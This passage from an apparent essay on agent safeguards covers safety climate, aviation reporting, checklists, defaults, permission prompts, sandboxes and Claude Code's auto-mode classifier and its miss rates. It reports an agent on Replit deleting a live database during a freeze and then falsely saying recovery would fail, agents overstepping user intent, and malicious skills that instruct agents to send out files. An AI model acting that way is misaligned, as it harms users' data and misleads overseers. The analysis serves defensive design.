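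Unlike Clarke, Beus and colleagues separated a group's shared safety climate from the views of individuals. They also reached a different result, finding that injuries predicted a group's climate better than the climate predicted injuries. This is probably because everyone on a site learns from an accident that the site is unsafe, so a poor climate can result from accidents as well as cause them. Surveying people first and counting injuries later solves only part of this problem, because old machinery or an overstretched manager could cause both a poor climate and future injuries.

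The measurements are also weak. Some questionnaires covered a single factor and others as many as 12. Some asked how dangerous the job was, not just how workers thought their employer treated safety, and Beus and colleagues found that such extra content inflated the results. They also cite an audit suggesting that US workers left up to two thirds of injuries and illnesses unreported, for reasons such as fear of discipline or of losing a bonus. A company that makes honest reporting easier may therefore look more dangerous in injury records.

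This research still offers some guidance to a company choosing what to improve. Employees' belief that management was committed to safety was the most robust predictor of injuries in the meta-analysis. Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, found that safe behaviour was most strongly related to safety knowledge and motivation, followed closely by climate. If a manager praises speed and never asks about the sandbox, the team will probably conclude that the sandbox doesn't matter much.

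### A rule that rewards honesty

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System meets several of Reason's conditions by law and policy. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the programme in 1975 and asked NASA to receive the reports, because pilots would be reluctant to confess to the regulator that could suspend them.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) invites pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics, dispatchers and "any other person" to report actual or potential safety problems, online or on a postage-free form. NASA time-stamps the strip bearing the reporter's name and returns it as a receipt, normally without keeping a copy. It also removes identifying details from the report. The FAA promises not to ask for reporters' identities or use the reports to punish anyone, but these promises don't cover information about crimes and accidents.

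Someone who has broken a rule gets further protection by reporting within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, it can still investigate and record a finding, but it will not fine the person or suspend their certificate. The waiver applies only to unintentional violations and does not cover crimes, accidents or cases that reveal a lack of competence. It also excludes anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. Controllers in a separate reporting programme follow that programme's rules instead.

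Suppose a pilot strays into restricted airspace by mistake. The pilot thinks there is a 5% chance that the FAA will find out, and a suspension would cost $10,000 in lost earnings. Confessing to an ordinary regulator would make the penalty almost certain, so the pilot has a strong reason to keep quiet. Reporting to NASA leaves the 5% chance unchanged but removes the suspension, so a report that takes perhaps half an hour to write saves the pilot an expected $500. In the cost inequality, the receipt adds to *b*, the side benefit of doing the safe thing.

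The waiver makes honesty easy only because the FAA enforces its rules. Its $500 value comes entirely from the chance of being caught. If the FAA never detected violations, or never punished them, the waiver would be worth nothing and the pilot's only reason to be honest would be goodwill.

Pilots and others have used the system heavily. Reason gives an early average of about 400 reports a month, rising to more than 2,000 a month by the mid-1990s, with over 30,000 in 1995. So people will report under such rules, but these numbers don't measure how many accidents the reports prevented. We also cannot infer from them how common each kind of error is, because people have the most reason to report violations that somebody else may have noticed.

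An AI company could copy much of this design without waiting for a legal duty to report incidents. A developer who accidentally gave an agent the key to a live database could tell a safety team outside their management chain, receive a dated receipt and keep their bonus. The company could still punish anyone who deliberately switched off a compulsory safeguard. Freelancers have no employer or regulator who could waive a penalty, so the design offers them only an easy form and useful feedback.

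### Why the surgical checklist worked in one study and not another

A checklist is one of the least demanding safeguards, and two large studies of surgical checklists reached very different results. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested a 19-item World Health Organization list in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. Surgical teams went through it aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient left the operating room. They confirmed the patient's identity, checked that antibiotics had been given, introduced themselves by name and discussed what might go wrong.

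The researchers compared 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the list with 3,955 afterwards. Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Each hospital had a local investigator leading the project, support from its administration and a full-time data collector. Before starting, the investigators also learned where their hospitals were falling short.

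From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry pushed every hospital to use a surgical safety checklist by requiring them to report publicly how often they used one. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared 109,341 procedures at 101 hospitals in a three-month period before each hospital adopted its checklist with 106,370 in a three-month period afterwards. The risk of death within 30 days or during the hospital stay went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the risk of complications went from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

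| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | 8 volunteer hospitals in 8 countries | 101 hospitals in Ontario |
| Introduction | Local leads, feedback and training | Public reporting, no required team training |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |

Chance alone does not explain the gap between the two studies. The Ontario results are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, but not with the near-halving in the first study. Ontario's patients were at lower risk, and 61% of them had outpatient surgery, so the checklist had fewer deaths to prevent. But complications also fell in the richer hospitals of the first study, from 10.3% to 7.1%.

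Poor use of the list is a more convincing explanation. Ontario's hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. The Hospitalist covered Harvard patient safety expert Lucian Leape's editorial on the study under the title *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues, 2014) reports interviews with 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists across Canada, 17 of them in Ontario. Several said that staff marked the list as complete when it was not. One Ontario surgeon said that "Nurses are biased to mark it complete" because a manager would otherwise ask why the operation had gone ahead.

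The interviewees also described colleagues who were out of the room or not listening, and many had received little training. One anaesthetist said of the list, "It's been forced on us." Hospitals had often changed the list to fit their routines and make it easier to use, and some had removed the moments when the whole team was supposed to talk. Making a safeguard more convenient may therefore remove the part that makes it effective. Only a small minority of invited staff agreed to take part, so the interviews cannot establish how common these problems were, but direct observation elsewhere supports these accounts. Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015), in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, used trained staff to observe 854 procedures in ten hospitals and found that compliance fell short, even though hospitals in the state called the list standard practice.

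The first study may also have overstated the benefit, because it had no comparison group and people often perform better when they know that researchers are watching. At one hospital, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0% even though teams completed all six measured safety steps for 94% of patients both before and after they adopted the list. Better teamwork could explain the drop, but so could extra attention or luck.

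Later evidence gives the checklist some support. Patient Safety Solutions' *The Great Checklist Debate* (2015) describes a randomised trial in two Norwegian hospitals, where complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which was not statistically significant. *Safety of surgery* (González Mariño, 2024) reviewed three meta-analyses that all linked the checklist to fewer deaths and complications. However, most of the underlying studies were observational, which leaves room for bias, and overall confidence in the meta-analyses' results was rated "critically low" on a standard tool for judging how well such reviews are conducted. The checklist probably helps teams that really use it, but how much is uncertain. Canadian doctors who had promoted it objected to the Ontario study's methods in a reply that Longwoods published, but the study is still good evidence that a mandate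 can produce near-perfect records without a clear benefit to patients.

Ontario's mandate made ticking the box the easiest option. An AI company would create the same problem if it asked every team to confirm that its agents run in a sandbox, since confirming takes a second and building a sandbox can take an afternoon. The company could avoid this by having software check the sandbox setting on each machine. A conversation about what an agent might do wrong is harder to verify automatically, so for that the company would need a local leader, training and time set aside, as the eight hospitals had.

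### Safety culture inside AI companies

There is little research from 2025 and 2026 on safety culture inside AI companies. The closest evidence comes from the two interview studies of agent builders, by Lyu and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues. Some of the interviewees' accounts, such as those of code reviewers giving up, resemble Rasmussen's drift. But interviews at one point in time cannot show that a team has become less careful. Neither study was designed to compare safety climate between companies or to test whether it predicts later incidents, so the field has no equivalent of Clarke's correlations.

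AI companies are well placed to collect better evidence. British Airways supplemented pilots' voluntary reports by scanning flight data recorders for events outside safe limits, and kept the crews' identities from management. An agent's harness can log every action the agent requests, so a company could survey its teams about safety climate and then count how often their agents try something dangerous over the following year. Such a study would avoid the under-reporting that weakens research on injuries, provided the teams could not switch off the logs.

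## Defaults and platform requirements

Training and incident reporting help only while people keep taking part in them. A default, the setting a system uses when nobody has chosen one, applies even to developers who never open the settings page. If an agent starts in a sandbox, for example, the developer has to change a setting to run it outside.

*The Limits of Defaults* (2021) cites two well-known results. When a retirement plan was the default, 86% of new employees joined it, against 50% when they had to sign up. In a study of organ donation, 82% of participants agreed to donate when donating was the default, 42% when not donating was the default, and 79% when there was no default. Most people were evidently willing to donate, but making non-donation the default cut agreement by almost half. Similarly, some developers who run agents without a sandbox might have accepted one if the installer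 had prompted them to choose.

### Why people keep the default

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) discusses three explanations for why people keep defaults. The first is that keeping a setting takes less effort than changing it. The second is that a default looks like advice, so people are more likely to keep it if they trust whoever chose it. The third is that people compare other options with the default, and they tend to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. A developer who starts in a sandbox may therefore think mainly about the protection they would lose by leaving it, while one who starts with full access may think mainly about the files the agent could no longer reach.

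Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 comparisons of opt-in and opt-out choices, with 73,675 participants. Opt-out defaults raised uptake by an average of 0.68 standard deviations, which came to about 27 percentage points in the studies with a yes-or-no choice. Results varied widely, with 46 comparisons finding a clear positive effect, ten finding no clear effect and two finding that the default reduced uptake. Defaults worked better for consumer purchases and less well for environmental choices, possibly because people hold firmer views about the environment.

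To find out which explanation mattered most, two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design drew on effort, advice and the point of comparison. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like advice or like the status quo. Effort made no detectable difference, which casts doubt on relying mainly on convenience. But few of the studies deliberately varied how hard it was to opt out, so they could hardly have detected its influence. The difficulty of opting out varies much more among real defaults. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarised statement.

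Developers can usually turn off an agent's sandbox with one setting, so the effort of switching may do little to keep them inside it. They may be influenced more by what the default appears to recommend. OpenAI's Codex calls its unrestricted mode "danger-full-access", which makes OpenAI's recommendation clear. A developer who thinks the company is only protecting itself from blame will give that recommendation less weight.

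### The dispute over how well nudges work

A default is a kind of nudge, which changes how a choice is presented without forbidding any option or significantly changing the financial incentives. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021) combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, which they later corrected to 0.43. The average for defaults alone was 0.62. However, small studies with positive results were over-represented, which suggests that researchers left some disappointing results unpublished.

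Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with a method that combines several models of how results go missing. The overall average fell to 0.04. The estimates for the three main types of nudge, in standard deviations, were:

| Type of nudge | Before correction | After correction | Evidence on the average effect |
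|---|---|---|---|
| Information, such as clearer labels | 0.25 | 0.00 | Strong evidence that it is zero |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | Moderate evidence that it is zero |
| Structure, which includes defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | Undecided |

The title of the reanalysis is therefore too sweeping for defaults. The plausible range for the effect of structural nudges ran from 0.00 to 0.43. When Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the average effect of these nudges rose to 0.23, and the evidence favoured a real effect by about three to one.

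Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects to how both sides used averages. The correction models assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. If the curve's centre is close to zero, almost as many nudges must backfire as succeed, yet 91% of the observed estimates were positive. The models attribute the shortage of failures to researchers never publishing them. The data are also consistent with most nudges doing very little, a few doing a lot and hardly any backfiring. Even in the model that Maier and colleagues used, the nudges that work in the intended direction have an average effect of 0.26.

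Some of the pooled studies also generalize poorly. The largest effect, 3.08 standard deviations, came from a cafeteria that served bigger portions on some days. Diners who finished their main course all got the same score, which left so little variation that the difference looked very large. Measuring total calories for the meal in the same study gave an effect of about 0.80. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that an average across such different interventions is meaningless with or without a correction.

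For an agent's sandbox, the studies of defaults are more useful than the average effect for all nudges, but the 27-point estimate may still be too high. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for missing studies and found that, if anything, these seemed to have larger effects, but they warned that one of their tests is unreliable when results vary this much.

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) avoids the problem of unpublished failures by using the complete records of two US "nudge units", teams that test behavioural ideas for public agencies. Across their 126 trials, with more than 23 million people, the average nudge raised uptake by 1.4 percentage points. In 26 trials from academic journals, the average was 8.7 points. The typical group receiving a nudge had 484 people in the journal trials and about 10,000 in the government ones. A small trial can reach statistical significance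 only if it happens to find a large effect. The version of the paper published in 2022 attributes about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples.

These trials provide almost no evidence about defaults, because DellaVigna and Linos excluded the only trial that changed one. Government agencies could seldom change defaults, so the nudge units mostly sent letters and emails. The result is a better guide to what a company can expect from a reminder. If 1,000 of its developers run agents without a sandbox, an email as effective as the average government nudge would persuade 14 of them to use one. A default as effective as the average in Jachimowicz and colleagues' studies would lead 270 of them to use one, and a default half as effective would lead 135 to do so.

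Nobody has run this comparison on developers. An employee enrolled in a pension may not think about it again for years, but a developer notices the sandbox every time it blocks a command. Zhong and colleagues found that people turn sandboxes off after enough interruptions. A sandbox that is on by default will probably have its greatest effect in the first few days, and keep that effect only if ordinary work rarely runs into its limits.

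### Open, partial and closed agents

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, compared 21 agent products as they stood in April 2026, using public documents such as manuals, engineering blogs and incident reports. All 21 gave people some part in keeping the agent safe:

| Human check | Products offering it |
|---|---|
| Limits on the files, tools or networks the agent can reach | 16 of 21 |
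| Approval of actions while the agent works | 15 of 21 |
| Written rules for the agent | 14 of 21 |

A product counted if it offered at least one such feature, whether or not the feature was on by default. The written rules also vary in strength. In some products, a separate program enforces them. In others, the model reads the rules and is supposed to follow them, as with Claude Code's instruction file.

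Defaults matter more to users who never change the settings. An open default lets the agent do anything until the user restricts it. Aider, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, has no sandbox. A partial default allows common actions but requires approval for riskier ones. Cursor, for example, edited files automatically but asked before running shell commands. A closed default lets the agent do very little outside a small area until the user allows more. Codex started with permission to write in its own workspace and no network access, and GitHub's Copilot CLI asked the user to trust each folder.

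Wang and colleagues give examples of each design but no totals, and the categories overlap. They list Copilot CLI as closed because of its folder checks and also as open because of its "YOLO" mode, which skips all approvals. Other tools mix the designs on purpose. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, denied actions by default at the agent level but allowed tools that stayed inside its sandbox.

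Wang and colleagues report that open defaults were behind every public incident in the collection. The evidence is weaker than it seems because they do not give the number of incidents or compare how heavily people used each kind of product. They also acknowledge that closed designs cause more interruptions and take more work to configure. Most of the well-known products fell between the two, with prompts for some actions and an option to turn off repeat prompts.

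That last feature gradually widens the access of an agent that starts out closed. A prompt often includes an "always allow" button, and each click gives the agent a lasting permission. Wang and colleagues, who call the result scope creep, found that only two products, Cursor and OpenClaw, properly supported narrowing an agent's access again, and that none showed how far access had widened during a session. Even where users could remove permissions by editing a settings file, they rarely did.

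Choosing "always allow" is much riskier for some commands than for others. Always allowing a command that lists the files in a folder adds very little risk, but always allowing Python lets the agent run any program it writes, including one that deletes the folder. A developer trying to finish a task may see nearly identical prompts for the two and give both the same answer.

Expiring permissions would keep an agent from accumulating so many. Suppose a developer clicks "always allow" for two new commands a week. After a year, the agent would have about 100 standing permissions, many of them for projects that ended months ago. If each one lapsed after 30 days, the agent would have about nine at any time. The developer would have to approve some commands again, so expiry makes more sense for powerful commands than for harmless ones.

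### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a platform where people build apps by describing what they want, deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin was building. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that the agent deleted it during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any changes. The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work, but he tried anyway and recovered it.

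Wang and colleagues trace the deletion to settings that gave the agent write access to live data during development, and at one point use it to illustrate how permissions accumulate. An account from SaaStr suggests a simpler cause. By default, Replit's apps had used a single database for both testing and live data, so the agent could damage live records from the first day, without anyone clicking "always allow".

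Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". Within 72 hours, he announced that Replit would automatically give each app separate databases for development and live use. Replit also planned to move existing apps to this setup, improve its tools for restoring data and add a mode in which the agent could only plan. Before the incident, an experienced programmer could have set up a second database. Replit now does this for all its customers, many of whom have never managed a database and would not have known they needed a second one.

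According to Replit's documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database, which makes the separation a requirement as well as a default. The agent's work can still affect live data, however, because when the user publishes a new version of the app, Replit applies any changes in the development database's structure to the live one. If the agent deleted a column during development, publishing will delete it from the live data too. The user has to check for such changes before publishing, which is easy to forget.

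### From option to default to requirement

Large software platforms have often introduced a safeguard as an option, then made it the default, and sometimes eventually required it. Amazon took the first two steps with its storage service, S3, where companies kept exposing private files by accidentally making their storage areas, known as buckets, public. In November 2018 Amazon added a setting that overrides other permissions to block public access. In April 2023 it began turning the setting on for every new bucket, including those created with scripts rather than through the website. Customers can still turn it off, for instance to host a public site, and Amazon did not change existing buckets. There seems to be no public count of exposed buckets before and after the change, so its effect is hard to measure.

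GitHub, where developers store and share code, also made protection against leaked passwords and access keys the default for public projects. Its push protection scans code as a developer uploads it and stops the upload if it finds something that looks like a key. Developers can override a block by giving a reason. GitHub first sold the feature to business customers, made it free for public projects in 2023 and turned it on by default for uploads to those projects in early 2024. When it announced the change, GitHub said it had found more than a million leaked secrets in public projects in the first eight weeks of 2024. That figure shows how common leaks were, but not how many the default has prevented.

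Two-factor login could not become a default in the same way, because each user has to register a phone or another device. GitHub made it compulsory instead. When it announced the plan in May 2022, about 16.5% of its active users had turned on two-factor login. In March 2023, it began requiring it for people who contribute code, one group at a time, with 45 days' notice and a choice of methods. By GitHub's count, about 95% of the contributors who received the requirement that year complied, a rate few voluntary campaigns come near. The 95% covers only the contributors GitHub selected, whereas the earlier 16.5% covers all active users.

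Browser makers had less direct control because they do not run the websites people visit. They wanted sites to use HTTPS, which encrypts pages so that others on the network cannot read or alter them. In 2015, between 30% and 45% of the pages people opened in Google's Chrome used HTTPS, depending on the device. By about 2020, the share was 95% to 99%. From July 2018, Chrome labelled every unencrypted page "Not secure", which gave site owners a reason to switch. Switching had also become much easier since late 2015, when Let's Encrypt, a non-profit organisation, began issuing free certificates that web hosts could install automatically. These figures do not show how much of the increase came from the warning and how much from the free certificates.

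Google waited until nearly every site had switched to encrypted connections before it tightened Chrome's defaults further. In October 2025 it announced that, from October 2026, Chrome would ask users for permission before first opening an unencrypted public site. In 2015 the same rule would have interrupted people on more than half of the pages they visited, and most would soon have learned to click through the prompt.

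If a platform requires a safeguard too early, everyone at once faces a large *c* in the cost inequality. If it first makes the safeguard easy to adopt and waits until most people have done so, the requirement affects only those who haven't adopted it. Some of them never got round to it, but others have a good reason to refuse, so the platform still needs a way to grant exceptions.

### What agent platforms required in 2026

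Companies that sell access to models can enforce their rules by cutting off customers who break them. These rules mostly cover who uses a model and for what purpose. OpenAI requires some organisations to verify their identity before they can use its most advanced models through its API. Anthropic's usage policy requires a qualified person to review the output when a business uses Claude to advise the public in areas such as law and health care. Neither rule depends on whether an agent runs in a sandbox.

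A requirement to use one would be difficult for a model provider to check, because the provider receives only text from the harness. It can see that the model has asked to delete a folder, but usually not whether that folder is on somebody's laptop or in a disposable container. The company that makes the harness or hosts the agent is better placed to impose the rule, as Replit did.

Tool-connection protocols could also set conditions. The most widely used is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024 so that any agent could connect to any tool in the same way. The November 2025 version, in force at the start of 2026, has some firm rules about logins, such as requiring a tool's server to reject access tokens issued for a different service. But support for logins is optional. The specification also states that a person "should" always be able to refuse an agent's use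 of a tool, and that the protocol cannot enforce its security principles. Developers can therefore follow the specification and still build a tool without the human check.

Add-on marketplaces have more power because they can refuse to list something. OpenClaw's marketplace, ClawHub, distributes "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that give the assistant new abilities. At first, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish one. In February 2026, the security company Koi Security examined 2,857 skills and reported that 341, about one in eight, were malicious. Some included instructions to install a supposed prerequisite that stole users' passwords. OpenClaw then began sending skills to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, and blocking downloads of those flagged as malicious.

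The scan runs automatically, so it adds almost no friction for honest publishers. It is weaker against skills whose danger lies in their wording. A malware scanner may find nothing wrong with a skill that uses only ordinary English sentences to persuade an agent to send private files to a stranger. OpenClaw warned that the scanning would not catch everything.

A marketplace could also check each add-on once and show everyone the result, instead of leaving the check to its users. Wang and colleagues mention tools such as mcp-scan, which examines an MCP server and reports its risks before someone installs it. At present each user has to know that the tool exists, run it and understand the result. If 10,000 people install the same add-on and each spends five minutes on the check, they spend more than 800 hours in total.

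### The seat-belt interlock

A platform or government can lose a safeguard by forcing it on people who won't tolerate it. In the 1970s most American drivers did not wear seat belts, although their cars had them. Federal safety rules led carmakers to fit the 1974 models with an interlock that kept the engine from starting until the people in the front seats buckled up.

The device increased belt use. Observers found that roughly 60% of drivers of interlock cars wore their belts, about twice the share in the previous year's models. But it also infuriated drivers. The seat sensor could mistake a bag of groceries for a passenger, and the car would then not start. Many owners disconnected the device or left the belt fastened behind them. Others complained to Congress, which in October 1974 banned regulators from requiring interlocks. The same law also banned them from requiring a milder safeguard,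 a warning buzzer that lasted longer than eight seconds, and Congress did not lift that restriction until 2012.

Belt use eventually rose after states began to require it by law, starting with New York in 1984, and about nine in ten Americans in front seats now wear belts. People could therefore accept compulsion, but they had objected to the interlock because it kept their cars from starting, often for no good reason, and they couldn't override it.

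GitHub's login rule avoided most of these faults. Users had weeks to prepare and could choose their login method, and once they had registered a device, they seldom had to think about it. An agent's sandbox is more like the interlock because it can interfere at any moment. If an agent takes 500 actions a day and a compulsory check wrongly blocks 1% of them, the developer faces five mistaken blocks daily. At a rate of 0.01%, there would be one about every 20 days. A company that wants to make the check compulsory should measure this rate first, and give developers a quick way to report a mistaken block and get past it.

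### The objection about power

Platform rules spread quickly because a few companies control products that many people use. That concentrated control is also the main argument against such rules. The company that writes a rule is unelected and may have commercial reasons for it. A firm that sells an agent and also runs a marketplace could declare a rival's add-ons unsafe, or require a sandbox that only its own cloud service provides. Small developers would find it hard to tell a real safety rule from one designed to keep them out, and even harder to challenge it.

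A dispute over Android shows how a platform's safety requirements can be hard to separate from its control over developers. In August 2025 Google announced that developers would have to verify their identity before people could install their apps on most Android devices, even from outside Google's own store. The rule was to begin in four countries in September 2026. Google argued that it would make it harder for criminals to spread malware under false names. F-Droid, a volunteer-run catalogue of free Android apps, said the requirement would end its project and give Google control over software that Google did not distribute. In November 2025, after such complaints, Google said it would let experienced users install unverified apps after a series of warnings.

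The same concern applies to agents, since nearly all the products that Staufer and colleagues examined depend on models from three companies. A bad rule from any of these companies would affect much of the market. Similarly, if developers shared a single standard sandbox, attackers could use one flaw in it against everyone who relied on it.

Even when each developer is left to decide, the platform still has power over the outcome because it sets the default. Defaulting to full access is as much a decision made for users as defaulting to a sandbox. Replit's customers were subject to such a decision before July 2025, and most of them probably didn't know it.

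The objection is stronger against requirements than against defaults, because developers can change a default. It is also weaker when the rule states a result, such as "the agent cannot write to live data", and lets developers use any product that achieves it. Where an unsafe agent would mainly harm the person running it, a restrictive default with a clear way to turn it off seems sufficient. A requirement is easier to justify when the agent holds other people's data, because those people cannot change the setting. The platform should then publish its reasons and let somebody outside the company hear appeals, since the developers it rejects may have no other platform to use.

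## Approval prompts and what can replace them

Permission prompts protect a developer only if the developer reads them. Each prompt takes only one click, but a busy agent can produce hundreds in a day. Once approval fatigue sets in, the developer can still face every interruption but get very little safety in return.

### How warnings lose their effect

Psychologists call it habituation when a response weakens as a stimulus is repeated. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues measured habituation in everyday phone use. Over three weeks, 102 students installed apps on their own Android phones from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app that requested one of four dangerous permissions, such as charging their credit card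 or deleting their photos, and had tested them on the list.

The students saw fewer than five warnings per weekday on average. At first they refused 87% of the risky apps. By the end, those who always saw the same design refused only 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing appearance refused 76%. A break of a day or more restored some of their caution, but not enough to stop the decline. In a closing survey the students still rated the four permissions as very worrying, so ignorance does not explain why they refused fewer apps. They may have learned that nothing bad happened when they ignored a warning.

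Web browsers had a similar problem. In spring 2013, people using Chrome clicked through 70% of warnings that a site's security certificate was faulty, but only 23% of warnings about malware. Website owners often set up their certificates wrongly, so many of the certificate warnings were false alarms. People dismissed the most common kind of certificate warning most often and most quickly, and nearly half of those who clicked through it decided within 1.5 seconds. The malware figure shows that people do heed some warnings, even ones they can dismiss with two clicks.

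An agent's prompts are more like the certificate warnings, because nearly all of them concern something harmless. Suppose a developer sees 100 prompts a day and one in 1,000 asks for something dangerous. A dangerous request would then appear about once every two working weeks. Reading each prompt for ten seconds would take almost 17 minutes a day, or nearly three hours for each dangerous request, and the developer would still have to recognise the danger.

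### What Claude Code's users do with prompts

In its manual mode, Claude Code can read files freely but asks for approval before most edits and commands. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They approve only 61% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks.

If 97% of requests were safe and wanted, a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of them, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. The comparison with plans is suggestive, but a developer can also reject a plan because they prefer a different design.

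Users' settings are better evidence. Anthropic found that 62% of users had turned the prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. The 62% includes people who silenced one harmless command, so it overstates how many have given up on prompts. The 25% is more worrying, although some of those sessions may run inside a container, where skipping the prompts is reasonable. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's terminal users had written their own rules for approving shell commands automatically. Many of these rules let any program written in a language such as Python run without a prompt.

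OpenAI saw the same behaviour with Codex. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that frustrated users switched to full access, wrote rules that were far too broad, or approved commands they did not fully understand. A "sizable minority" of users in OpenAI's internal traffic allowed every command that began with "python".

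In the cost inequality, the developer incurs *c* again with every prompt and can avoid it entirely by changing one setting to turn prompts off. Frequent prompts can therefore leave a developer with less protection than a weaker safeguard that interrupts less.

### A sandbox instead of prompts

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced Claude Code's built-in sandbox, which replaces most prompts with two limits on shell commands. Commands can change files only in the project folder and connect only to approved websites. The file limit also protects the network limit, because an agent that could tamper with the system could escape the sandbox and reach the open network. The operating system enforces both limits on commands and any programs they start.

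The agent works without asking inside these limits and prompts the developer when a command needs something outside them. Anthropic found that the sandbox cut prompts by 84% in its own use. With that reduction, a developer who used to see 100 prompts a day would see 16. Each would involve an action outside the limits, so it would deserve more attention than the average prompt did before.

The 84% figure measures interruptions and is weak evidence about harm. It also comes from the company that built the sandbox, whose staff presumably know how to configure it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring and some work cannot be done in isolation. A developer who asks an agent to deploy a website, for example, has to let it reach the live server.

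Some prompts therefore remain, and over a long session they add up. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative count from OpenAI's internal use, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside Codex's sandbox. Each of the other 720 would have stopped the agent until somebody answered the prompt.

### An automated check

A second model can answer most of these requests in place of the developer. Claude Code does this in auto mode. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced it in March 2026 as a middle path between approving every action by hand and checking nothing. It became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans in August, and Anthropic's documentation now lists it as the starting mode on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code. Organisations can turn it off, and those with Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law still start in manual mode.

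Auto mode lets routine actions through and sends riskier ones to the second model, which compares each action with what the user asked for and blocks it if it looks destructive, irreversible or aimed at something outside the user's environment. The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the developer for approval. In one case at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. The check blocked the attempt and prompted the user for a decision.

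In tests Anthropic published in March 2026, the check blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions among 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do more than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

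Anthropic's model first makes a quick judgement that leans towards blocking, then reconsiders anything it has flagged. Anthropic could have built a stricter check by using the quick judgement alone, which would have missed only 6.6% of dangerous actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. For an agent that takes 500 actions a day, that is more than 40 false alarms, compared with two for the full check.

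The lenient version can still be safer if false alarms make people turn the check off. Suppose everyone keeps the lenient check, which misses 17% of dangerous actions, while some users turn off the strict one and run with no check. The strict check then stops fewer dangerous actions overall once more than about one user in nine turns it off. Losing that many users seems quite possible, since a quarter of Claude Code sessions started with the checks off.

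Anthropic also removed two reasons not to use auto mode. It stopped charging subscribers for the extra computing the check requires. And Claude Code now sets aside users' broadest approval rules when a session enters auto mode, so users do not have to find and delete rules that would let commands skip the check.

### Testing people and the check on the same commands

To compare auto mode with human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company to use Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. In each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no damage. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%).

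The published totals are enough to work out how the two sets of decisions overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The testers would have stopped only six that the check missed, and they would still have had to answer all their other prompts.

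Testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. Vance and colleagues found a similar decline, but over weeks rather than within a single session.

The experiment probably makes people look less careful than they are. The testers were not working on their own code, and a mistaken approval had no consequences for them. A developer who might lose a week's work has more reason to read the prompt. Anthropic was also testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. But even if developers caught four times as many of the commands as the testers did, they would catch 54%, still far fewer than the check.

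The March results don't settle the comparison between people and auto mode. Anthropic collected the 52 cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so people had already caught some of them.

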